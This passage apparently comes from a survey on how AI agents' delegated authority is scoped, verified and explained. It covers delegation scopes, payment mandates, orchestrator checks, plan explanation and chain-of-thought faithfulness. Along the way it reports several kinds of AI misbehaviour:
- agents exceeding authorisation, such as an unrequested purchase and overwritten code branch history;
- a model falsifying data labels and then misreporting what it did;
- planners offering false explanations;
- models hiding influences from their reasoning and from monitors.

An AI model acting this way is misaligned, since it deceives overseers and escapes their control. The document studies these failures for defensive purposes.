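A sturdier protection is to make sure that no hand-over adds authority. In Gallo's model, a request starts with a set C₀ of permitted pairs, each consisting of an operation and a resource, and every later step has a set of its own. The rule is that each set must lie within the one before:

Cₙ ⊆ … ⊆ C₁ ⊆ C₀

A permission missing from C₀ can't appear later in the chain. The manager's original grant doesn't include paying 6,000 euros, so the second agent's treasury credential can't authorize the payment. This applies only within the chain. If the second agent books the payment as treasury business, it starts a new chain in which the payment appears authorized. Gallo notes that preventing this also requires checking every action and reliably identifying which request caused it.

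*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a fuller definition. A scope S has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and prohibited combinations of actions X. Combining two scopes gives

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

When two scopes are combined, the result keeps only the permissions found in both, but every prohibition found in either. Suppose the manager's scope allows approving invoices and changing suppliers' bank details, but not both in one job, since an agent that did both could redirect a payment. The assistant's scope allows these two actions and sending email. The combined scope keeps the two actions and the ban on doing both in one job, but drops email. No agent further down the chain can remove that ban.

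Software can enforce this only if it can determine which of two scopes is narrower. "Under 200 euros" is narrower than "under 500 euros". But "invoices from regular suppliers" is neither narrower nor wider than "invoices under 500 euros", and a program can't work out their overlap until somebody defines "regular". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that the general ordering of scopes still depends on the domain.

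Somebody also has to choose the smaller scope, and passing on everything is less work. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes an attempt to train a main agent to choose better. In one case, the main agent has to judge whether a reported land boundary change is justified, and it splits the work among AI agents acting as image, survey and legal analysts. After training, it gave each analyst a much narrower set of tools and files than the untrained model had, and the task still succeeded.

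### What tokens and credentials establish

Few agents today carry proofs. Many online services instead use OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to their account at another service without sharing their password. When a user connects an agent to her bank, she sees a consent page listing *scopes*, which are broad permissions such as "make transfers". If she agrees, the agent receives an *access token* to present with its requests. This is typically a *bearer token*, which works for whoever holds it.

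*Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope can cover transfers in general, but not a specific one such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A proposed extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a scope include the amount and the payee. But each call then needs its own scope, so the user again has to confirm every step.

Theft of the token is easier to deal with. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests, among other designs, a token bound to a private key, which the agent must prove it holds each time it uses the token. The implementation passed all eight test cases, including a stolen token without the key and a replayed proof. But the researchers wrote the list of permitted actions for each task themselves, so the tests don't show whether a token matches what a user wanted.

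South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want websites to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific user, and that it has permission for specific actions. Their proposal extends OAuth and a related identity standard, OpenID Connect. The user issues a signed credential that identifies the agent, describes its properties and lists its permissions and their limits. In one of their examples, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had a doctor's abilities and gives it a patient's full records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only handle text, so it ignores the video in its diagnosis, and the doctor overlooks its caveat. If the credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have asked a person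 to review the video.

None of this determines which permissions a task needs. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) have the server that issues the tokens decide. It compares the meaning of the task with the access the agent requests, and grants the smallest set of scopes that will do. When a later system, *CAPMAS* (2026), used a language model for this kind of matching, the model picked exactly the right permissions about 91 percent of the time, choosing at most 10 tools out of 3,176. The tasks were synthetic, and the system knew the list of tools in advance. In the other 9 percent or so, the agent has too few permissions or too many, and the user will probably notice only when one is missing.

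The tokens in CAPMAS also can't gain permissions as they pass from agent to agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates two protections. A model may choose the initial scope, and cryptography prevents later hand-overs from expanding it. If the model chooses too broad a scope, every agent down the chain can receive the excess permission with a valid signature.

### Did the user mean to buy it?

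Knowing where an agent's authority came from matters most when the agent can spend money. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three records may be accurate. The user may have approved the agent's access weeks earlier, so its token still permits checkout, and the retailer never learns that this task was only to search.

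Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses part of this with signed records called *mandates*. With a mandate, the user can approve a specific basket and price on the spot, or set conditions under which the agent may buy something later while the user is away. The merchant and the payment company can verify who signed the mandate and whether anyone has changed it since. In a dispute, the protocol's records can show what information each participant received.

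That would settle many disputes, but not all. Suppose a user asks for a shirt to wear to a wedding. The agent presents a basket listing "white shirt, $28", and she approves it, but the shirt turns out to be a gym top. The mandate is genuine and shows that she agreed to buy that item at that price, but not that it was the kind of shirt she meant.

Fortune's article outlines a way to catch some of these errors. The agent's provider keeps the original request and translates it into limits that other companies' systems can enforce. For the shirt, the limits are to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and give no other agent authority to buy. The user sees and approves these limits before the agent starts. This is the only step where anyone compares them with what she had in mind, so the check depends on how carefully she reads them.

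| Record | What a checker can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed grants with a proof | The request follows from the grants and the stated facts | Whether the facts are right and the grants express what the principal wanted |
| Bearer token | A service granted this type of access | Who is using the token, and for which task |
| Key-bound token | The user of the token also holds the right key | For which task |
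| Delegation credential | Which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permissions | Whether this action serves the current request |
| Payment mandate | The user approved these terms, and nobody has changed them | Whether the terms match what the user meant |

A purchase can also give an agent authority that nobody granted. An agent with permission to spend $50 on a cloud server may get an administrator's password with the server. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that payment checks don't determine whether the agent may use what it has bought. It proposes quarantining such purchases until a separate check establishes what they can do and whether that fits the task.

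Official standards for showing where an agent's authority came from are at an early stage. In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act. According to Fortune, the bill directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent and to keep auditable records of what the agent does. The bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking different companies' records, which is what the shirt buyer lacks. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, puts more weight on linking those records. According to its draft *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, the basis for an agent's authority becomes unclear when nobody can reconstruct the chain back to the original principal.

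### When one agent instructs another

The chain of authority can also break inside a single product. In many agents, an *orchestrator* plans a large job and starts *sub-agents* to do parts of it, each with a fresh context that begins with the orchestrator's instruction. Suppose a programmer asks for old branches (parallel versions of the code) to be cleaned up, meaning the ones on her own computer. The orchestrator tells a sub-agent, "Delete all branches on the shared server that are older than 30 days." A checker that reads only the sub-agent's conversation will find nothing wrong, because this explicit, specific instruction appears where a user's request normally would.

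In the notation of the 1993 calculus, the system has recorded "the orchestrator says s" as "the user says s". The calculus distinguishes these two statements and has a third form, "A quoting B", for an agent that reports someone else's words but may not have proof of a delegation.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic addressed this problem in Claude Code, its programming agent. In auto mode, a classifier (a language model that allows or blocks actions) replaces the human approver for riskier actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

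The classifier checks a delegated task when the orchestrator hands it over and again when the sub-agent finishes. At the hand-over, the classifier has access to what the user originally wrote, and it can block the delegation if the user didn't ask for anything like it. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did, because a web page or file it read may have contained hostile instructions. If this review finds a problem, the classifier adds a warning to the results but still passes them to the orchestrator.

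Anthropic doesn't report how often the hand-over checks succeed. It does report that the classifier as a whole let through 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as consent when it didn't cover the action. One user had asked to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which the classifier treated as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

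The check at delegation depends on the same judgement, since the classifier has to decide whether "clean up old branches" covers the shared server. Signed grants would stop the sub-agent's checker from mistaking the orchestrator's words for the programmer's, but even with her actual request, the checker would have to decide which branches she meant.

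## Explaining plans when the agent's model of the task is written down

Signatures and tokens can show who allowed an action, but a reviewer may also want to know why the agent chose it over the alternatives. An agent built on a language model answers that question by writing more text. Programs from automated planning, an older branch of AI, can compute the answer because they choose their actions from a written description of the task. This has let researchers in *explainable planning* define exactly what an explanation of a plan must achieve. Their work also shows which problems remain even when anyone can inspect the agent's reasons.

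### Planning problems and plans

A planner works from a *task model*, which has nothing to do with a language model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, build theirs from four parts:

- facts that can be true or false, such as "the arm is tucked"
- actions, each with a cost, *preconditions* that must hold before it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false
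- the initial state, meaning the facts that are true at the start
- the goal, meaning the facts that should be true at the end

A plan, in this setting, is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, with each action's preconditions holding when its turn comes. If plan π consists of the actions a₁ to aₙ, its cost in task model M is

C(π, M) = c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) if π reaches the goal in M, and ∞ if it does not.

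C\*(M) is the lowest cost that any plan achieves in M, and a plan with that cost is *optimal*.

Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to carry a block from one place to another. It can topple if it drives with its arm out, so its task model requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso before driving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The optimal plan is to pick up the block, tuck the arm, drive, and put the block down. Someone new to the robot would probably expect the same plan without the tucking.

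### What a step is for, and why not something else

A reviewer may first ask what a particular step is for. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a standard way to answer, which is to follow the *causal links* from the step to the goal. For a robot delivering a block, tucking the arm makes driving possible, driving brings the block to its destination, and putting it down there achieves the goal. The reviewer can look up every link in the task model. However, a wasteful plan has causal links too, since a detour still brings the robot to its destination even if a shorter road would also have worked.

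When people ask about a plan, they usually want a comparison. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 participants three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90 percent were *contrastive*, meaning they asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. People often leave the alternative unstated, so an answer can address the wrong one. Krarup and colleagues retell a story in which the bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anyone at all.

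Their method turns the question into a restriction and plans again. For Fetch, it would go like this:

1. The user asks why the robot tucks its arm.
2. The program turns her question into a restriction, "the plan must not include tucking".
3. It adds the restriction to a copy of the task model.
4. The planner solves the restricted problem, and the user compares the result with the original plan.

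In this case the planner finds no plan, because driving requires a tucked arm and no other action tucks it. If she asks instead why the robot doesn't also crouch, the planner returns a plan that is one action longer and achieves nothing extra. She can keep adding restrictions, and Krarup and colleagues accept that she may end up convinced that her own plan is better.

A reviewer could use the same method to find out how a limit would affect the plan. She might ask for a plan that never touches the customer database, and learn that it takes an hour longer or that no such plan exists. She has to use the planner's names for actions and objects. The comparison is also only as accurate as the task model, because a mistake in the model affects both plans.

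### Reconciling two pictures of the task

Replanning can show a reviewer that her preferred plan fails, but she may still not see why if she pictures the task differently from the agent. Chakraborti and colleagues treat this difference as the reason an explanation is needed. They distinguish the agent's own model of the task, M_A, from the human's idea of it, M_H. The agent's plan π is optimal in M_A but looks suboptimal or impossible in M_H. An explanation is a set of corrections to M_H, and finding these corrections is called *model reconciliation*.

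To compare the two, they break each task model M into a set of single statements, Γ(M), such as "driving has the precondition that the arm is tucked". Correcting M_H gives an updated model M′. An explanation is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the updated model:

C(π, M′) = C\*(M′).

The *minimally complete explanation* is the one that satisfies this with the fewest changes, so it minimises |Γ(M′) Δ Γ(M_H)|, the number of statements on which M′ and M_H differ. Every change must also bring the human's model closer to the agent's, so the agent may add only statements that are in its own task model and remove only statements that are not.

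Suppose an agent has to plan a delivery. The reviewer expects it to take the direct road, which costs 2, but it plans to go over a bridge, which costs 4. The agent's task model contains the fact that the direct road is closed, and the reviewer's doesn't. In her model, the agent's plan costs 2 more than the cheapest one, so the agent seems to be wasting money. Once she adds the closure, the direct road no longer reaches the goal and its cost becomes infinite. The agent's plan is now the cheapest in her model too, so adding a single fact has reconciled the two models.

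To find this fact, the program searches through possible versions of the reviewer's model. It first checks whether π is optimal in M_H. If not, it tries every version with one correction, then every version with two, and so on, until it finds one in which π is optimal. The corrections in that version form a smallest explanation, because the program has already ruled out every smaller set. Chakraborti and colleagues speed up the search by first trying corrections that concern actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the reviewer expected.

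A minimal explanation can stop working when the reviewer learns another true fact. Say there is also a tunnel route, which costs 3 and consists of an approach road and the tunnel. The reviewer believes the approach road is closed and the tunnel is open, but the approach road has reopened and the tunnel is closed.

| What the reviewer has learned | Cheapest route in her model | Is the bridge route optimal there? |
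|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Direct road, 2 | No |
| The direct road is closed | Bridge, 4 | Yes |
| The direct road is closed and the approach road has reopened | Tunnel, 3 | No |
| The direct road and the tunnel are closed | Bridge, 4 | Yes |
| All three facts | Bridge, 4 | Yes |

The second row is the minimally complete explanation. It fails in the third row, when the reviewer hears that the approach road is open again and wonders why the agent isn't using the tunnel. The fourth row is the *minimally monotonic explanation*, the smallest one that stays complete whichever of the remaining differences she learns about later. The program finds it by starting from the agent's model and searching for the largest set of facts it can leave out without ever making the plan look wrong. In this example, the explanation can leave out only the reopened approach road.

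In tests by Chakraborti and colleagues, explanations were often much shorter than a full list of the differences between the models. In a planetary rover domain where the models differed in ten places, one or two corrections were enough. But the search can be slow. On one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds when the models had three differences and almost two hours when they had ten.

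The facts in such an explanation account for the plan. An engineer can mark the direct road as open in the agent's task model and run the planner again. If the planner now chooses the direct road, the closure was the reason for the detour.

### The same fact, if it were false

Now suppose the direct road is open, but the agent takes the bridge because its provider earns a commission on the tolls. The agent tells the reviewer that the direct road is closed. She updates her model and gets the same numbers as before. The direct road's cost is infinite and the cheapest plan costs 4, so she accepts the bridge.

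The only rule that excludes this explanation is that corrections must agree with the agent's own task model, and the reviewer can't see whether the agent has followed that rule. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without it, a planner could give explanations it "knows are not true". The optimality test doesn't protect the reviewer, because it checks whether the plan makes sense given what she now believes, even if those beliefs are false.

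The preference for short explanations makes things worse, since a lie can be shorter than the truth. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives an example from a search of a building after an earthquake. A searcher takes a roundabout path because rubble blocks the obvious one in several places. A truthful explanation would have to mention every blocked place, but the searcher could explain the path just as well by falsely saying that one particular door is blocked.

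They asked 147 people whether such a white lie is acceptable. Many thought so, including about 60 percent of those who imagined telling it to a robot. Approval disappeared when participants heard that the teammate would find out, except when the teammate was a robot. Participants also judged an explanation that was accurate but unfaithful, meaning it played no part in choosing the path. When one human gave it to another, more than half approved and only 15 percent objected, and support was higher when a robot gave it to a human. So people may be content with a true explanation even when it isn't the real reason for the choice.

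An honest minimal explanation also leaves things out. In the delivery example, the reviewer who hears only about the direct road still has the tunnel and its approach road the wrong way round on her map. The error does no harm if she is judging only this plan, but it could if she uses the map to make her own plans. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn more generally in their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that an agent able to shape people's mental models could also use that ability to deceive them.

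Reconciliation still helps a careful reviewer because she learns what to check. She can look up one road closure on the highway authority's website instead of retracing the whole plan. If the closure is real and the rest of her model is right, the bridge is the cheapest route.

A plan that is optimal in both models may still be outside the agent's authority. This happens if the bridge is on private land and neither model contains a rule against crossing it. Reconciliation covers a limit only if somebody has written it into the task model, for instance by making the owner's permission a precondition of crossing.

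### What people did with these explanations

In a user study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with two experiments set in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The robot had an up-to-date map of a damaged building, but its human commander had the old one.

In the first experiment, 22 participants played the robot, and each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. The 12 participants who only had to convince the commander that the plan was correct and optimal mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people do produce minimally complete explanations themselves, at least when asked to be brief. But participants were less sure that map corrections were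 sufficient than that they were necessary, and many added notes in their own words, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of a specific alternative.

In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the plan on each of 12 maps was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could give up 5 points to see an explanation, or skip the map without losing any. After an explanation, participants chose correctly in the great majority of cases, and most of them strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

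When the plan was already optimal on their own map, they also asked for an explanation about a third of the time. People are not perfect planners, so a plan that follows from everything they know may still not look right to them. The formula doesn't account for this, because it treats no further explanation as necessary once the plan is optimal in the human's model.

An agent can also avoid explaining by choosing a plan that the human expects. In this study, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that needed no explanation had a much higher cost of 16, and intermediate plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

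The experiments provide little evidence about whether explanations would protect people from a dishonest agent. All the robot's corrections were true. Participants were told they would lose 400 points for approving an unworkable plan, but every plan was workable. They also had no way to check a correction against the building, so they would presumably have trusted a robot that invented blocked corridors just as much.

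### When the answer is "I can't" or "I mustn't"

A reviewer may also ask why the agent won't do everything she wanted. Sometimes the reason is that no plan achieves all her goals. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, explain these cases using two kinds of sets. A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest of the group achievable. A *minimal correction set* is a smallest group of goals the user can give up so that some plan achieves all the others. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so they form an unsolvable subset, and giving up either one is a correction. The parent learns which goals conflict and what she could give up, and the planner leaves the choice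 to her.

The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues describes several other approaches. An *excuse* is a change to the initial facts that would make the task possible, such as the tunnel being open. An *abstraction* is a simplified version of the task that is still impossible, so the user has less to think through. Some planners can produce a certificate of impossibility, which helps engineers but is usually too complicated for anyone else.

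When a planner finds no plan, one may still exist. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies tasks that combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities such as speed or water level. No general procedure can decide whether a plan exists for these tasks, and Sarwar proves only that no plan exists within set bounds. An agent that says "that's impossible" may have a proof or may have stopped searching, and it should say which.

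In other cases a plan exists but breaks a rule. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, built a system that keeps these cases apart. A robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it has money for only one. It has two rules:

- It must never leave the store with something it hasn't bought.
- It must leave the store with everything the user wants.

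The system counts how many items violate each rule. Every rule has a priority and a weight. The robot can trade off rules of equal priority according to their weights, but no amount of success on a lower-priority rule justifies breaking a higher-priority one. If it buys the glasses and leaves the watch, it breaks the second rule for one item. If it buys the watch and steals the glasses, it breaks the first rule, against stealing, for one item. The first rule has higher priority, so the robot buys one item and leaves the other.

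If the user then asks why the robot didn't *buy* everything, it answers that this was impossible. If she asks why it didn't *leave with* everything, it answers that it could have, but would have broken a more important rule. If she asks how it could have done that, it describes the theft it would have had to commit. And if she asks why it bought the glasses, it says that buying the watch would have been just as good under its rules. This last answer is useful because an agent that always gave a reason would have had to make one up here.

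To answer each "why" question, the system looks for an alternative course of action and compares its violations with those of the original plan. This is contrastive explanation again, but it compares broken rules instead of plan cost. The reviewer can see which limits conflicted and which one the agent put first, which an ordinary plan doesn't show. If she would have ordered them differently, she can object to that directly.

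Kasenberg and colleagues showed 89 people transcripts of such conversations. Some saw the full answers, some saw vague ones ("the alternative would have broken more important rules"), and some saw the rules in clumsy, near-literal translation. Those who saw the full answers agreed more strongly that they understood what the robot was saying and how it made decisions. They also trusted the robot more than those who saw the clumsy version did, but the difference in trust between full and vague answers could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The researchers asked people whether they felt they understood the robot, but didn't test whether they could predict what it would do next.

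*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), a companion paper by the same team, describes how a user can change the robot's rules in conversation. Telling the robot "you must not leave the store" adds a rule, and "you may leave the store" removes it. The user can also say "suppose" to ask what the robot would do under a different rule before adopting it. The planner and the robot's explanations use the same list of rules, so a rule can't drop out of one and stay in the other, as may have happened to Yue's instruction. But whoever talks to the robot can change its limits, and newer rules take priority over older ones, which again raises the question of who has the authority to make changes. The team suggests allowing only trusted users to remove rules and perhaps making some moral rules permanent.

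### What fails for agents built on language models

These methods assume that the program knows the human's model, that the agent has an explicit and correct task model from which it chooses optimal plans, and that it reports honestly from that model. The first assumption is doubtful for any agent, since nobody writes down everything they believe about a delivery. The others fail, or at least are no longer guaranteed, when a language model chooses the actions directly.

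Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, try to do without a complete record of what the human believes. They use the user's question to infer where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's model. Their wheelchair-mounted robot helps people with severe motor impairments. If a user asks why it can't grasp a "greenish cup", a language model matches her words to the robot's records. It checks whether the robot has a record of this type of object, whether the action is in fact possible, whether the robot currently detects such an object, and whether a missing precondition blocks the action. It answers with the first mismatch it finds.

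The user can also correct the robot. If it refuses to act because its records show the microwave as closed, she can reply that the microwave is open, and the system updates the records. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) formalizes such corrections, separating what is true from what the agent knows and allowing for agents with false beliefs. The distinction matters because the user can be wrong too, and a robot that accepts everything she says will pick up her mistakes. She may well know better than the robot whether a door is open, but that doesn't give her authority to lift a limit her employer has set.

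*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system that estimates the user's state of mind instead of her picture of the task. It treats her attention and understanding as hidden quantities and updates its estimates from her feedback. It then chooses the tone, detail and structure of an explanation that she is most likely to accept and find effective. A tired engineer, for example, might well appreciate a shorter text. The false road closure also achieved acceptance, so a system that aims for acceptance needs a separate check that the explanation is true.

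The lack of an explicit task model is a bigger obstacle. A language-model agent's representation of the task is spread across its context and internal computation, so there is no Γ(M_A) to compare with the reviewer's beliefs. The agent also may not have looked for the optimal plan. If the reviewer asks why it didn't choose a better one, the true answer could be that it never considered one. Kasenberg and colleagues' system cannot give that answer, because it assumes that the agent's choice was the best available under its rules. There is also no guarantee that a language model's stated reasons match what produced the plan.

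One remedy is to have the language model write the task model, usually in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and let a conventional planner do the planning. People can then read the task model on which the planner's explanations are based, but the language model may have written it incorrectly. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which generated task models looked well-formed but misdescribed the task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found that language models wrote formal goals even for requests that the task model could not express or achieve. A user who asks for something impossible may therefore get a correct plan for a different goal.

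A planner can catch some of these errors. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical one, in which the task model sounds plausible but omits a fact that the plan depends on, such as a connection between two places. The planner reports what is missing, and the language model adds it. This makes the task solvable even if the connection doesn't exist, in which case the repair has added a false fact to the task model.

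The planner can't detect a missing limit, because leaving one out only makes planning easier. Suppose a language model had turned Yue's request into a task model and dropped "don't action until I tell you to". A planner would have found an efficient way to empty the inbox and could have justified every deletion by its causal link to the goal. The explanation would have been faithful to a task model that was wrong. Vázquez and colleagues allow for an expert to review the file that their language model writes for the planner. For an inbox, that reviewer would have to be Yue, and she would need to see the limits in words she understands.

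Fouilhé and colleagues use language models mainly to translate between the user and a planner. One model turns the user's wishes into formal goals, another turns the user's questions into formal queries, and a third puts the computed answer into words. The planner and a separate program compute the conflicts and corrections. Even if language models can plan well on their own, this division of labour has the advantage that anyone can repeat the computation that produces the reasons.

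They tested it with 131 people, who had to choose among 19 family activities that couldn't all fit into an afternoon. About half could converse freely with the system, and the rest picked from fixed questions and received template answers. The conversational group found the explanations significantly more helpful, but their plans were not clearly better. They scored 20.8 out of 27 on average, compared with 20.5 for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

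Each translation can introduce an error, but the study measured errors in only one translation. The system interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, and most of its mistakes just led the user to ask again. The researchers switched off the translation of new goals so that everyone would work on the same task. They also didn't measure whether the final wording matched the computed answer, because the correctness of a summary is hard to score. With one conflict, a user could check the wording by displaying the formal result beside it. But the 19 activities had 224 minimal conflicts, so the language model had to choose which ones to mention and might have left out one the user cared about.

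## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

In most agents, a language model writes the plan, the reasons for it and the commands that carry it out, all by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything in its context. No separate program computes the reasons, as one does in the family-activity planner. Suppose Yue's agent tells her that it picked senders whose mail she hasn't opened for a year. That sentence may describe what led the model to its list, or it may just be the kind of reason people usually give for such a list, which is common in its training text. It will read well either way, and nothing in the mechanism makes the model check it against the computation that picked the senders.

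A stated reason can still affect what the model does next, because it becomes part of the text the model continues from. It could therefore have shaped an action only if the model wrote it before acting.

### Four texts a reviewer might read

A reviewer who wants to know an agent's reasons may get any of these:

- the *chain of thought*, which the model writes while reasoning, before its answer or action
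- a summary of the chain of thought, which many products show to users instead
- the plan offered for approval, a message that the model addresses to the reviewer
- the account that the model gives afterwards, when someone asks what it did and why

Outsiders rarely see the raw chain of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They want developers to show it at least to qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers. Even people who can see it may find it hard to read. In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to the agents' own reasoning.

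A model can mention a reason in its chain of thought and leave it out of its final answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave exam questions with planted hints to 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and searched their output for keywords that referred to the hint. The keywords appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero, so someone who read only its answers would have learned nothing about the hints. Keyword matching is crude, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that wide on its own.

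Explanations given afterwards can also be unreliable, because the model may be covering up something it did. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

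The chain of thought looks like the best of the four, because the model writes it before acting and mostly not for the user. Most tests of faithfulness therefore examine the chain of thought.

### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the basic idea in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts, they put a bias into the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers moved toward the bias, but their reasoning gave some other explanation and never mentioned the bias.

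Young's version of the test goes like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Count the answer as influenced if it has changed and now matches the hint.
4. For influenced answers only, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is

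faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

Suppose the model answers 100 questions and the hint changes 30 answers, 24 of them to the hinted option. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 18 of those 24, the faithfulness rate is 18/24, or 75 percent. The calculation excludes the 70 unchanged answers and the 6 that changed to some other option. The rate doesn't measure how easily hints change the model's answers. Here, 6 answers in 100 changed to the hinted option without the reasoning acknowledging the hint, but a model that follows hints more often could have several times as many with the same 75 percent rate.

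*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, when a hint influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a reviewer can't treat length as a sign of faithfulness.

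Among 10,276 answers influenced by hints, Young found that the rate of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, almost double what Chen and colleagues had measured. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that his judge accepted more things as an acknowledgment.

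The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on how it is judged. Young scored the answers in two ways. The first method accepted any chain of thought containing a phrase such as "the professor said" as faithful and passed only the rest to a panel of language models. By this method, 97.3 percent of the chains of thought influenced by the professor counted as faithful. The figure fell to 53.9 percent when a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can evidently mention the professor and then present its answer as its own independent work. This may be worse for a reviewer than if the model hadn't mentioned the professor, because she sees that the agent noticed the remark and concludes that it set the remark aside.

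By the stricter method, the models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules. They acknowledged 79.4 percent of the influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 percent of those that said the model had given the same answer before. This pattern is unhelpful for checking authority, because some of the pressure to overreach in AuthorizationBench came from somebody without authority remarking that an extra step would be fine. Such a remark is more like the professor's hint than the stolen answer key. If agents disclose influences at work as these models did on exam questions, their reasoning will often leave such remarks out.

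### Influences that arrive through tools

The hint in an exam question is in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools, as Yue's agent did when it fetched her mail. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether getting information from a tool rather than the user's message changes what the chain of thought contains.

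The researchers asked 15 open-weight models for a view on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt included a clue to the user's opinions, which appeared with the same wording in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. Some clues were explicit, such as a short description of the user's politics. Others were implicit, such as a batch of emails from which the model had to infer the user's politics. The researchers then checked whether the answer followed the user's preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

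All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the clue came through a tool, and less often when it was implicit. To see how much influence goes unrecorded overall, Gema and colleagues combine two rates:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60 percent of those, then one in five answers (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2) follows the preference with no record of the decision in the reasoning. For every model, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue came through a tool.

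Gema and colleagues told models to attribute every relevant piece of information and state how it shaped the answer. The gap between how openly the models acknowledged clues in the user's message and clues from the tool narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about clues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either. So a reviewer who makes an agent quote the words it relies on can look up those quotations, but she can't assume that the agent has listed everything that influenced it.

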